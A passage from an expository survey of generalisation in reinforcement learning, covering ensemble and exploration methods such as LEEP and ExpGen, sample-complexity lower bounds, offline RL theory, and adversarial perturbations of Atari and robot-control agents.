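PPO already gives its agents a bonus for random behaviour, but Ghosh and colleagues proved that the same amount of randomness everywhere can be nearly useless. For example, an agent might face ten junctions in a row, with the goal after either ten left turns or ten right turns, and return to the start whenever it takes a wrong path. The best agent without memory chooses at random at the first junction and then keeps turning the same way, which succeeds on half of its attempts. If it also turned the wrong way 10 per cent of the time at each later junction, it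 would succeed on only about 19 per cent. A completely random agent would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. The agent should be random where it is uncertain and consistent elsewhere. This may partly explain why Keshari found that sampling actions beats taking the most probable one in some Procgen games but not in others.

### An ensemble that disagrees

Nobody can calculate P(M|D) for a video game. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), which trains several policies on different selections of the training levels:

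1. Draw four random selections from the 200 training levels, with replacement, so that the selections overlap but differ.
2. Train a separate policy on each selection with PPO.
3. Combine the four policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.
4. Throughout training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one.

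The loss for policy i is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_i) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{comb}}(\cdot|s))\big]$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty comes from a bound they proved. In the approximate POMDP, the combined policy earns at least the average return of the individual policies on their own levels, minus an amount that grows with their disagreement.

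Suppose that three of the policies choose "left" with probability 0.9 and "right" with 0.1, and the fourth does the opposite. The highest probability for each action is 0.9, so the combined policy chooses each with probability 0.5. Averaging the four policies would give "left" a probability of 0.7. LEEP therefore acts much more randomly when even one policy favours a different action, but it still favours "left" when all four policies do.

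LEEP was tested on four Procgen games in which earlier agents had a large generalisation gap. Its four policies together received the same amount of experience as one PPO agent. After 25 million steps, LEEP scored 6.5 on unseen levels of Maze, compared with 5.1 for PPO, and 3.7 on unseen levels of Heist, compared with 2.8 for PPO. With longer training, it also beat PPO in Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO, but its results varied less between runs.

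The benchmark's scale puts the return of an agent that cannot see the screen at 3.5 in Heist and 5 in Maze. LEEP barely passed this level in Heist, so its result there is less impressive than it looks. The improvement in Maze is more convincing, because LEEP avoided a decline that occurred with PPO. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than that of the untrained network, which acted at random.

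In further tests in Maze and Heist, four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so LEEP's advantage does not come only from using several networks. Averaging the policies also gave worse results. Distral, a multi-task learning method with a similar penalty, learned the training levels faster but did not generalise better. In Maze, returns on new levels rose from 5.1 with one policy to 5.9 with two, 6.5 with four and 6.9 with eight, when each policy received the same number of updates.

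### Exploring during the test

LEEP becomes more random when its policies disagree, but random moves are a slow way to explore a maze. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, replaced them with a policy trained specifically to explore. Its reward has nothing to do with the goal of the game. At each step it earns

$$r_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{\text{NN}} \rVert$$

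where s_t is a reduced version of the current screen and s_t^NN is one of the most similar screens from earlier in the episode. The reward is high when the screen looks unlike anything the agent has already seen, so the policy learns to keep moving to new places. It has a memory, which it needs in order to know where it has been.

This exploring policy generalised much better than policies trained on the game's own reward. With 200 training levels, its score in Maze was only 1.7 per cent lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 38.8 per cent lower for a policy trained on the reward. The gaps were 8.5 and 27.5 per cent in Jumper, and 4.3 and 13.1 per cent in Miner. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily memorise the route to the goal in a particular maze, while exploration is more varied and does not depend on where the goal is. They do not give a full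 explanation.

Their algorithm, ExpGen, combines this exploring policy with ten others trained to win. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. If they disagree, it follows the exploring policy for a few steps, which may bring it to a place where they agree again. The number of steps is random, because otherwise the agent could get stuck moving back and forth between exploring and returning.

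The table gives returns on unseen levels after training on 200 levels. IDAAC, described earlier, separates the policy and value networks and hides the order of screens from the policy.

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
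| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

Exploring during the test brought large gains in Maze and Heist, where IDAAC had achieved little. In BigFish, IDAAC produced nearly all of the improvement and exploring added nothing. The main cause of failure therefore seems to differ between games, and acting badly under uncertainty is only one such cause. LEEP's score in Miner has a simpler cause, which is that it never learned the game. It earned 1.9 on the training levels, where PPO earned 11.3.

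A further comparison in Maze shows that the kind of exploration matters. An agent that took a random action when the ten policies disagreed earned 6.2 on new mazes, close to LEEP's 6.6, while one that used the exploring policy instead earned 8.2. All these agents earned between 9.3 and 9.6 on the training mazes, so better learning of those mazes cannot explain the difference.

Zisselman and colleagues set the required level of agreement separately for each game: eight out of ten in Heist, six in Maze, and only one in games such as StarPilot, which means no agreement was needed. ExpGen therefore needs tuning so that it explores only when exploration is worthwhile. Exploration is also dangerous if one wrong action can cause a disaster, as it might for a robot or a car, whereas a wrong turn in Maze only wastes time. Zisselman and colleagues suggest also estimating how bad each action could be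 and ruling out the unsafe ones, but they did not test this.

Explore-Go, described earlier, puts the exploration at the start of training episodes instead. This lets the agent learn what to do in more states, but gives it no new way to respond when it is uncertain on a new level. Weltevrede and colleagues saw signs of better test results in only three of the 16 Procgen games, and signs of worse results in two.

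### What an ensemble contributes

An ensemble can also improve generalisation without helping the agent to act under uncertainty, as with the averaged copies of a finished agent that Weltevrede and colleagues studied. In the task with the two-jointed arm, one copy earned 0.78 at new shoulder positions, an average of ten copies earned 0.86 and an average of 100 earned 0.98. All of them earned 1.17 in training. Their bound on the loss in performance has the form

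$$\text{loss} \;\le\; c\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where N is the number of copies, κ measures how poorly the training positions cover all the possible rotations, and c, C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the task and the networks. Averaging cancels out the accidental differences between networks, so the combined policy treats rotated versions of the same situation more alike. It does not explore or change its mind after a mistake.

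Ten copies also outperformed the original agent in the four-room grid, which lacks such a symmetry. They learned from varied play that took only about 12 per cent as many steps to gather as the original agent took to train.

Some of LEEP's improvement could therefore come from combining networks rather than from handling uncertainty. Its advantage over an unpenalised ensemble does not fully separate the two effects. ExpGen provides stronger evidence, because random actions and the exploring policy gave very different results with the same kind of ensemble.

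### When one policy is right everywhere

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge an exception to the argument for the epistemic POMDP. If one policy is optimal in every environment that fits the evidence, the agent can follow it without knowing which environment it is in. This exception is narrow, because a policy that is optimal in almost all of those environments can still do badly on average. Suppose that an action gives a reward of 1 at each step in 99 per cent of the possible environments and −200 in the rest. Always taking this action is optimal with probability 0.99, yet its average reward is −1.01 per step. Choosing at random, with equal probability, between this action and one that gives no reward halves the average loss.

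*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) had earlier proposed a similar condition for designing benchmarks, namely that one policy should be optimal on every training and test level. Supervised learning meets this condition automatically because the correct label for a picture does not change from "cat" in one example to "dog" in another, so a single function can give the best answer to every example.

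In reinforcement learning, a benchmark can break this principle by accident. For instance, an experimenter may vary gravity in a simulated walking task but show the agent only the positions and speeds of its joints. The best movement for a given observation then depends on gravity, so no policy based only on the current observation can be optimal in every level. Irpan and Song would restore the principle by giving the agent the missing information, either as the strength of gravity itself or as a memory of recent steps from which to work it out.

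An environment can satisfy the principle of unchanged optimality and still have the problem that Ghosh and colleagues describe. The guessing game satisfies it, since naming the right label is optimal for every picture. So does Procgen's Maze, where the agent sees the whole layout and the shortest route is always best. In both cases the optimal policy exists, but the training levels do not reveal all of it. The principle concerns the levels that actually exist, while the exception to the epistemic POMDP requires one policy to be optimal in every environment the agent still has reason to consider possible. More training levels rule out more of these environments, which is consistent with the generalisation gap closing once there are enough levels.

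### Reinforcement learning or any sequence of decisions

In a plain-language account of the argument, Ghosh writes that uncertainty is not specific to reinforcement learning, but that an agent can handle it in ways a classifier cannot, because it acts repeatedly and sees the results. The same would be true of an agent that had learned without rewards. A network trained to copy a perfect player of the guessing game would see only correct first guesses, so it too would not learn what to do after a wrong one.

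The successful agent in the guessing experiment also needed very little reinforcement learning. It combined a classifier trained by supervised learning with a fixed rule never to repeat a guess. The difficulty comes from having several tries with feedback between them, so all learners that make decisions in sequence face it. It disappears when the learner makes only one decision, even if that decision is still rewarded.

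*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) provides evidence from imitation learning. Human experts demonstrated tasks while some of the information was hidden from them. In a maze game they could see only part of the maze, and in a peg-insertion task with a real robot they could not see the shape of the hole. The experts therefore had to explore, and networks that copied them generalised better to unseen tasks than networks that copied experts who could see everything. The training needed no reward, but the designer has to choose what to hide for each task. If too little is hidden, the experts don't explore, and if too much is hidden, they wander almost at random.

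The same reasoning applies when an agent learns from recorded data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between two levers, only one of which appears in the data. That lever pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will always pull it. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the other lever first and keeps to it only if it pays better, because it loses a little if the new lever is worse and can gain a lot if it is better.

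### Whether memory is enough

If the best policy needs memory, we can give the agent memory and train it on many levels, so that it learns to adapt within an episode. This is a form of *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn. It suits the walking task with hidden gravity, because the agent starts every training episode uncertain about the gravity and has to infer it from what happens.

Memory works less well when the agent can recognise its training levels. PPO with memory scored 9.5 on the training mazes and 5.4 on new ones, while PPO without it scored 9.1 and 5.6. Zisselman and colleagues then hid the walls and the goal, so the agent saw only its own position and had to discover the layout by moving. An agent with memory solved 85 per cent of its 128 training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones. It had learned to use its first few moves to identify which training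 maze it was in.

Ghosh and colleagues found much the same when they added a network that used the episode to predict the training level. Its predictions were right more than 99 per cent of the time, but the agent given them did not generalise better than PPO. An agent that can identify its training level exactly faces no uncertainty, so its training does not reward learning to explore.

Memory helps when training preserves the uncertainty that the agent will face in the test. Ni and colleagues did this by training many models of the environment on the same recording. The models make similar predictions about situations that the recording covers well and different predictions elsewhere. An agent with memory then practises in episodes that are each simulated by one of the models. It isn't told which one, so it has to learn how to infer this during the episode. This directly approximates the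 epistemic POMDP. On 33 standard sets of recordings, the method was about as good as the leading pessimistic methods, and it achieved the best result on seven. It did best where the recorded play was poor.

These tests show that an agent can learn to use its memory under this kind of uncertainty. They took place in the environments that the recordings came from, so they do not measure how well the method would handle new levels.

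## What learning theory proves about the difference

Learning theorists study how much data any algorithm would need to find a good policy. Some of their results show how to turn reinforcement learning into a supervised problem. Others show that reinforcement learning can need exponentially more data than supervised learning, even with an equally good model.

### Reusing experience

In supervised learning, a single labelled picture can test every candidate classifier. In reinforcement learning, an episode normally tests only the policy that produced it, because an agent that turns left at the first junction learns little about policies that turn right.

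This makes a large difference to the amount of data. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that every episode could test every policy in a set Π. By a standard bound, the average returns over n episodes are within ε of the true expected returns for all the policies at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a million policies, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 876 episodes. If each policy needed 876 episodes of its own, the total would be 876 million.

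Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, show how to evaluate many policies on the same simulated experience. They assume two possible actions and a simulator that can start from any state. They try both actions from the first state, then both from each resulting state, and so on, which produces a *trajectory tree*. They can then score any policy on the tree by following the branches it chooses. With enough trees, the policy with the highest average score is close to the best of the policies being compared.

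This also works for infinite sets of policies. Two policies can earn different returns on a tree only if they choose different actions somewhere in it, and a simple class of policies can choose actions on a finite number of trees in only a limited number of ways. Kearns and colleagues measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*, a standard quantity from supervised learning. It is the largest number of situations in which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. The number of trees needed depends on this dimension but not on the number of states in the environment.

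Building the trees takes a lot of simulation. With two actions and 20 moves, one tree contains more than two million simulated moves, and each extra move doubles its size. Kearns and colleagues also give a method for a learner that can only watch random play from the start, but the data it needs also grow exponentially with the length of the episode, because random play agrees with a given policy on all 20 moves only about once in a million episodes.

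Their guarantee is only that the chosen policy will be nearly as good as the best one in the class, so it holds even if the class contains no good policy. Theorists call this *agnostic* learning. Supervised learning has the same kind of guarantee without the exponential factor.

### Drawing the randomness in advance

*PEGASUS*, a follow-up by Ng and Jordan, avoids the trees by assuming more control over the simulator. In a maze with a slippery floor, for example, the agent might slip on 20 per cent of its moves. Before the episode, the experimenter draws 20 random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each move, and the agent slips on move t if number t is below 0.2. Ng and Jordan call a starting state plus such a list a *scenario*. Within one scenario, each policy has only one possible route and one return, so the experimenter can score every policy on the same scenarios.

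The number of scenarios needed grows only polynomially with episode length. In one test, Ng and Jordan used 30 scenarios to train policies that ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. The longest of 500 test rides was about 1.07 km, while policies from an earlier method typically rode about 7 km to reach the goal.

Wang and colleagues used the same idea to study the generalisation gap. They write each step of an episode as

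$$s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}\big(s_t,\ \pi_\theta(s_t),\ \xi_t\big)$$

where θ is the policy's weights and ξ_t is the random input drawn in advance for step t. The return is then a fixed function R(ξ; θ). Changing the policy changes this function but not the distribution of ξ, so ordinary supervised theory applies.

Wang and colleagues assume that the environment, the policy and the reward are all smooth, meaning that a small change in the input can cause only a proportionate change in the output. The most important constant is ν, the largest factor by which a difference between two states can grow in one step, including the effect of the policy's different reactions to them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the average return on n training episodes and the expected return in the test is then at most

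$$O\!\left(\beta\sqrt{m/n} + c\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}\right) + L_r\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big[\varepsilon\,\nu^t + \zeta\,(1+\nu+\dots+\nu^{t-1})\big]$$

The O term is the overfitting error, up to a constant factor. Here m is the number of weights in the policy, β measures how strongly the return can respond to a change in those weights, and c is the range of possible returns. The sum covers changes in the environment. In it, ζ is the largest change in the outcome of any one step, ε is the largest change in the starting state, and L_r measures how quickly the reward varies between states. The bound holds for every policy in the class at once, so it remains valid as the policy changes during training.

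If ν is 1.1, a difference of 0.01 between two starting states can grow to about 138 after 100 steps. If ν is 0.9, it shrinks almost to zero. The bound is therefore useful mainly in environments that dampen disturbances, or in short episodes.

Wang and colleagues also ran simulations with episodes of 128 steps. They altered either the starting state or the outcome of every step and measured the gap in total reward.

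| Size of the alteration | Gap with an altered start | Gap with altered steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.477 | 451 |
| 100 | 0.659 | 8,260 |
| 1,000 | 0.532 | 73,300 |

Altering every step did far more harm, as the theory predicts, because the effects accumulate. Smoother policies also had somewhat smaller gaps when no step was altered.

The assumptions fail in many of the environments where researchers measure generalisation. In a maze with separate cells, a tiny change in a random number can decide whether the agent moves or stays put, so the steps are not smooth. The bound is also loose for large networks, because its first term grows with the number of weights. With a million weights and 10,000 training episodes, √(m/n) is 10 before multiplying by β. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not explain why networks with so many weights can generalise well,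 and supervised learning theory has the same problem.

Smoothness matters even for very simple policies. Ng and Jordan give an example with infinitely many actions, each of which wins or loses 1 with equal probability. Each policy always takes one fixed action, so its true value is 0. But if the simulator uses a different rule for each action to turn a random number into a win or a loss, then however many scenarios are used, some action will win in all of them and have an estimated value of 1.

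Even when these bounds hold, they limit only the gap between estimated and true returns. In a game without randomness, a single scenario is enough to measure every policy's return exactly, so the gap is zero, but the learner still has to find a policy with a high return.

### The combination lock

Suppose a lock opens only after one particular sequence of 20 left or right moves. An agent gets a reward of 1 for opening it and 0 otherwise. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and each failed attempt rules out only one, so the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

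A supervised learner would be told the right move at each step, so 20 labels would be enough. The lock is hard because there are a huge number of options and the reward reveals nothing about the options not tried. The sequence alone does not make it hard. If every correct move earned its own reward, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination, because a wrong move leaves only one alternative. A single choice among 1,048,576 unlabelled buttons involves no sequence, but it would be just as hard as the lock.

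*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses a lock of this kind, built as a branching tree with a reward at the end of one branch. The agent knows in advance where every action leads, so its only difficulty is finding the reward.

But a lock has no pattern to learn. Du and colleagues asked whether a good representation, such as a network's learned features, would make the search manageable.

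### When the right answer is in the model class

Let φ(x) be a list of d features of an input x, and suppose that the correct output is a weighted sum of them:

$$y = \langle w, \varphi(x)\rangle$$

Theorists call a problem *realisable* when the true function belongs to the class of models that the learner is using, as it does here. Linear regression then needs little data. Without noise, d independent examples determine the weights w exactly. With noise, the average squared error on new inputs from the same distribution is roughly d/n times the variance of the noise. With 100 features and 10,000 examples, the error is about 1 per cent of that variance.

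In reinforcement learning, the corresponding assumption is that the optimal values Q*(s, a) are a weighted sum of features of the state and action. There are still only d weights to learn, but the agent has no labels. To observe the optimal value of an action, it would have to act optimally afterwards, which it doesn't yet know how to do. Du and colleagues also emphasise that the agent doesn't know which states to learn about. With a fixed distribution of data, their assumptions would be enough for efficient supervised learning.

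Features can predict the value of every state accurately and still be almost useless for finding the reward. The proof uses a tree of states with one rewarded state, and gives each state a random list of features. In a high-dimensional space, random directions are nearly at right angles. If the weights equal the features of the rewarded state, the predicted value is therefore about 1 for that state and about 0 for all the others. But finding those weights is the same problem as finding the reward.

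With about 11,000 features, every end state of the 20-move lock can have its own direction, with no prediction off by more than 0.1. A lock with 40 moves needs only about twice as many features, but it has more than a trillion sequences. In general, if the values of all policies are within δ of a weighted sum of d features, the number of episodes needed can be at least of order

$$\min\big\{|S|,\ 2^H,\ e^{d\delta^2/16}\big\}$$

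where |S| is the number of states and H the number of steps. This is a limit on data, so extra computing power does not remove it.

A simple representation of the best *policy* does not help either. For the lock, the best policy needs only a single feature, +1 for left and −1 for right, and a positive or negative weight for each step, so there are 20 signs to learn. Du and colleagues proved that the search can remain exponential even if a clear margin separates the best action from the others, a condition that makes classification easier. With only one step, the problem becomes ordinary linear classification and needs little data. Cloning an expert's solution also needs only a polynomial amount of data, even allowing for compounding errors.

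### Exact values and fixed recordings

The result for values depends on allowing some error in the predictions. If the optimal values are exactly linear and the environment has no randomness, an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy chooses a suboptimal action at most d times. Du and colleagues left open whether exactly linear optimal values are also enough when there is randomness.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that planning can require exponentially many samples even when the optimal action values are linear in known features and a simulator can start from any state. In their example, everything is deterministic except the rewards at the last step. The best action is clearly better at the first step, but its advantage shrinks by a constant factor with each further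 step. If an advantage of 0.25 halves 20 times, it falls to about 0.0000002, which is too small to detect amid the randomness of the final rewards. The learner could instead look for the best action at the first step, but there are exponentially many actions to try. The example therefore does not settle what happens when there are only a few actions.

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves a similar result for learning from a fixed dataset. It assumes that the values are linear in the features and that the data cover all the features well. Ordinary regression would succeed under these conditions.

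A simple case shows how errors can grow. Suppose a state combines 100 basic features equally, scaled so that its feature vector has length 1 and each entry is 0.1. If the learner underestimates the weight of every basic feature by 0.001, it underestimates the value of this state by 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01. If the states recorded one step earlier all lead here, the weights learned from them will be 0.01 too low. The error can grow tenfold again at each earlier step, reaching 1 after three steps in total. Bootstrapping passes errors back in this way, but the theorem applies to every algorithm that learns from the recording.

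| Source | What the learner can rely on | How it gets data | Data needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Values of all policies are nearly linear | Tries any state, with known transitions | Exponential in H, with enough features |
| Du and colleagues | Best policy is exactly linear, with a margin | Tries any state, with known transitions | Exponential in the smaller of H and d |
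| Weisz and colleagues | Optimal values are exactly linear | Simulator that starts anywhere | Exponential in H or d |
| *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* | Values are linear and the data cover the features | Fixed recording | Exponential in H |

Stronger assumptions can make learning efficient. For example, Weisz and colleagues cite algorithms that need only a polynomial number of simulator calls when the values of every policy, not just the best one, are exactly linear.

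### How similar environments must be

These lower bounds concern a single environment. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies what a set of environments must have in common for an agent to learn one policy that works well in all of them.

They start from an older result, the Simulation Lemma. Suppose that two environments have the same states and actions, that their rewards differ by at most ξ_r at any step, and that their transition probabilities differ by at most ξ_T. The returns of any policy π in the two environments then satisfy

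$$|J_1(\pi) - J_2(\pi)| \;\le\; H\,(\xi_r + \xi_T)$$

If two environments have the same transitions and their rewards differ by at most 0.001 per step, a policy's returns over 20 steps differ by at most 0.02 between them, so a good policy for one is good for the other. If the rewards differ by up to 0.05 per step, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing when returns lie between 0 and 1.

Malik and colleagues proved that efficient generalisation may be impossible once environments differ by this much, about 1/H per step. In their example, all the environments have the same deterministic transitions, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment. Each environment is also easy to solve on its own. Yet finding a policy whose average return is within 0.25 of the best linear policy's can take exponentially many trials.

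They illustrate these conditions with robot tasks that each have several acceptable goals but share only one. An agent that solves one task may head for a goal that the others lack. So an agent that can easily learn each level separately may not be able to efficiently learn what the levels have in common.

Generalisation becomes tractable if a single policy is nearly optimal from *every* state in every environment, and not only from the start. This resembles Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality. Malik and colleagues' algorithm also needs a way to estimate the best achievable return from any state of a given environment. It builds the policy one step at a time:

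1. Sample many environments and repeat the actions chosen so far.
2. Try each possible next action in every sampled environment, and estimate the best return achievable afterwards.
3. Keep the action with the highest average, and go on to the next step.

The algorithm's complexity is polynomial because it never has to reconsider an earlier choice. But it works only if the same actions lead to the same state in every environment, so it could not handle mazes with different walls. It also needs a lot of data. With two actions, 20 steps, an allowed error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee requires about 295,000 sampled environments at each step, compared with 200 training levels in the standard Procgen test.

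The condition on shared policies also assumes that a suitable policy exists. It does not address how an agent should act when it cannot tell which environment it is in, which is the problem that motivates the epistemic POMDP.

### Two kinds of error in recorded data

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for learning from recordings of several environments. Their method estimates the value of a policy separately in each recorded environment, lowers uncertain estimates, and chooses the policy with the highest average. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected return on new environments from the same distribution falls short of the best policy's by at most

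$$7\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(6N/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; 2U$$

Here n is the number of recorded environments, and N is roughly the number of distinct policies in the policy class. Wang, Yang and colleagues call the first term the supervised learning error. It depends on the number of environments, so recording more play in the same ones cannot reduce it. The second term is the reinforcement learning error. U is the uncertainty of the value estimates, summed along the route the best policy would take and averaged over the recorded environments, so this term is small if the recordings cover that route well.

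This agrees with Mediratta and colleagues' finding that recording play on more levels helps much more than recording more play on the same levels. The bound's numerical values are much less informative. With 200 environments, N equal to a million and δ = 0.05, the first term alone is about 3, even though returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 182,000 environments.

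The method has to know which environment each recording came from. Wang, Yang and colleagues show why with two environments that look identical and last for one step:

| Action | Reward in environment V | Reward in environment W | How often it was recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Almost always in V, never in W |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Rarely in V, never in W |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | Never in V, always in W |

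In the merged recording, actions 1 and 3 always earned 1 and action 2 always earned 0. An algorithm that learns from it will choose action 1 or 3, which earns 0 on average across the two environments, whereas action 2 would earn 0.5. Labelling the recordings would show that actions 1 and 3 were each tried in only one environment, but not that action 2 earns a reward in W, because nobody tried it there. This information belongs to the second term of the bound.

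Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that examples like this help explain why cloning generalised better than offline reinforcement learning on Procgen. But a policy cloned from this merged recording would also choose actions 1 and 3 and earn 0 on average. And Procgen levels usually look different from one another, so an agent can often tell them apart without labels.

### What the worst case leaves out

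A worst-case lower bound means that no algorithm can succeed efficiently on every problem that meets the bound's assumptions. Neural networks can represent linear functions, so lower bounds for linear functions also apply to networks. Showing that a network can represent the right values or policy therefore isn't enough on its own to guarantee efficient learning, however large the network is.

The bounds do not show how often real tasks are this hard. Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not unusual, because almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard to search. But features learned from a game are not random. Similar screens often have similar values, so an agent can learn about one from experience with another. The proof deliberately removes any such connection. Du and colleagues suggest that further assumptions, for instance about how rewards are distributed, could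 be crucial.

Some real tasks resemble the lock, such as the hard Procgen levels that agents could not learn when trained on one alone. But unlike the lock, Procgen also has easier levels that give agents rewards to learn from.

Most of the lower bounds also concern the search for a good policy in one environment, not the gap in performance between training levels and new ones. Mediratta and colleagues' clones learned from recordings of successful play, so they did not have to search, yet they still had a large gap.

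## Adversarial inputs, hostile opponents and changed dynamics

In the experiments so far, agents met new situations by chance. Someone who wants an agent to fail can search for the situations it handles worst, either by altering what it sees or by playing against it. An agent can also fail without an adversary, for instance because a real floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

### Small changes to the input

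An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network make a mistake. An image classifier can give a different label to a photograph that looks unchanged to a person.

Tiny changes have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a network simply multiplies each input by a weight w_i and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does best by moving every input in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the output by

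$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

An Atari agent typically sees four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. If all the weights have the same size and ε is 0.001, the attack changes the output as much as switching 28 pixels from black to white. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically change the output about a sixth as much as switching one pixel.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, note that deep networks are often linear over surprisingly large regions, so the same reasoning roughly applies to them. The *fast gradient sign method* uses the gradient of the loss J in place of the weights:

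$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here η is the change to the input x, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. A game has no labels, so Huang and colleagues used the policy's highest-ranked action as y.

Huang and colleagues tested agents trained with three algorithms on four Atari games by making small changes to their input images. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Changes designed for one agent also harmed others trained on the same game, though less so when the other agent had used a different algorithm. There was some reason to expect agents to be harder to attack in this way than classifiers, because each agent gathers its own data and two agents trained on one game might therefore rely on different features. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, so the algorithm affects the size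 of the problem, but none of the three prevented it.

Some changes even carry over from one game to another. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, calculated a harmful change from a single screen, then added it to every screen of a new episode. The table gives the loss in score, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had always taken the worst action.

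| Game | Random noise | Change from the same game | Change from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

These results depend on how the change is calculated. With a second method, changes from another game did no more harm than noise in three of the six games.

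Korkmaz explains the pattern with an idea from image classification, that networks rely on *non-robust features*. These features help to predict the right answer, but a tiny change to the input can make them indicate the wrong one. Unlike the accidental features discussed earlier, they remain useful on new data from the same source, so ordinary training does not discourage their use. Korkmaz concludes that they come from the games rather than from a particular training algorithm. However, all the agents were deep networks that took Atari screens as input, so the cause could also be something these networks share. Neither explanation involves rewards, exploration or bootstrapping, so both suggest that the weakness is inherited from machine learning.

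### What a sequence of decisions adds

In JamesBond, Korkmaz found that adding the same change to every screen reduced the agent's performance by 0.61, while calculating a new change for each screen reduced it by only 0.10. The fixed change kept pushing the agent towards one action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. The recalculated changes did less damage because they pushed it towards different actions. Which change harms an agent most therefore depends on what happens on later screens.

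Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalise this as a *state-adversarial MDP*. When the true state is s, an adversary shows the agent a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all screens that differ from the true one by at most ε per pixel. The agent acts on ŝ, but the environment continues from s. For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst possible adversary is

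$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The last term makes the adversary take the future into account, so it may induce a mistake that doesn't reduce the agent's immediate reward but leaves the agent in a worse position later. The adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP in which the action is the choice of ŝ and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore train the adversary too.

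In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with PPO and attacked agents that control simulated robots. In the second-to-last row of the table, the attacker uses an estimate of long-term value to choose the worst action at each step.

| Attack on a PPO agent | Score in Ant | Score in HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
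| None | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Changes the current action as much as possible | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Aims for the action with the lowest estimated value | 268 | 489 |
| Adversary trained by reinforcement learning | −872 | −660 |

The attacks designed to account for future effects did far more damage. The weaker of the two made the robots stop, while the trained adversary made them move in the wrong direction.

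An agent can have this weakness without a neural network. In the same paper, an agent with a table of exact values crossed a small grid to a target while avoiding traps. Its policy was optimal when its observed position was correct. When an adversary could shift that observed position by one cell, the agent repeatedly walked into a trap and never reached the target. A policy with a small memory, calculated for this particular adversary, earned close to the full reward.

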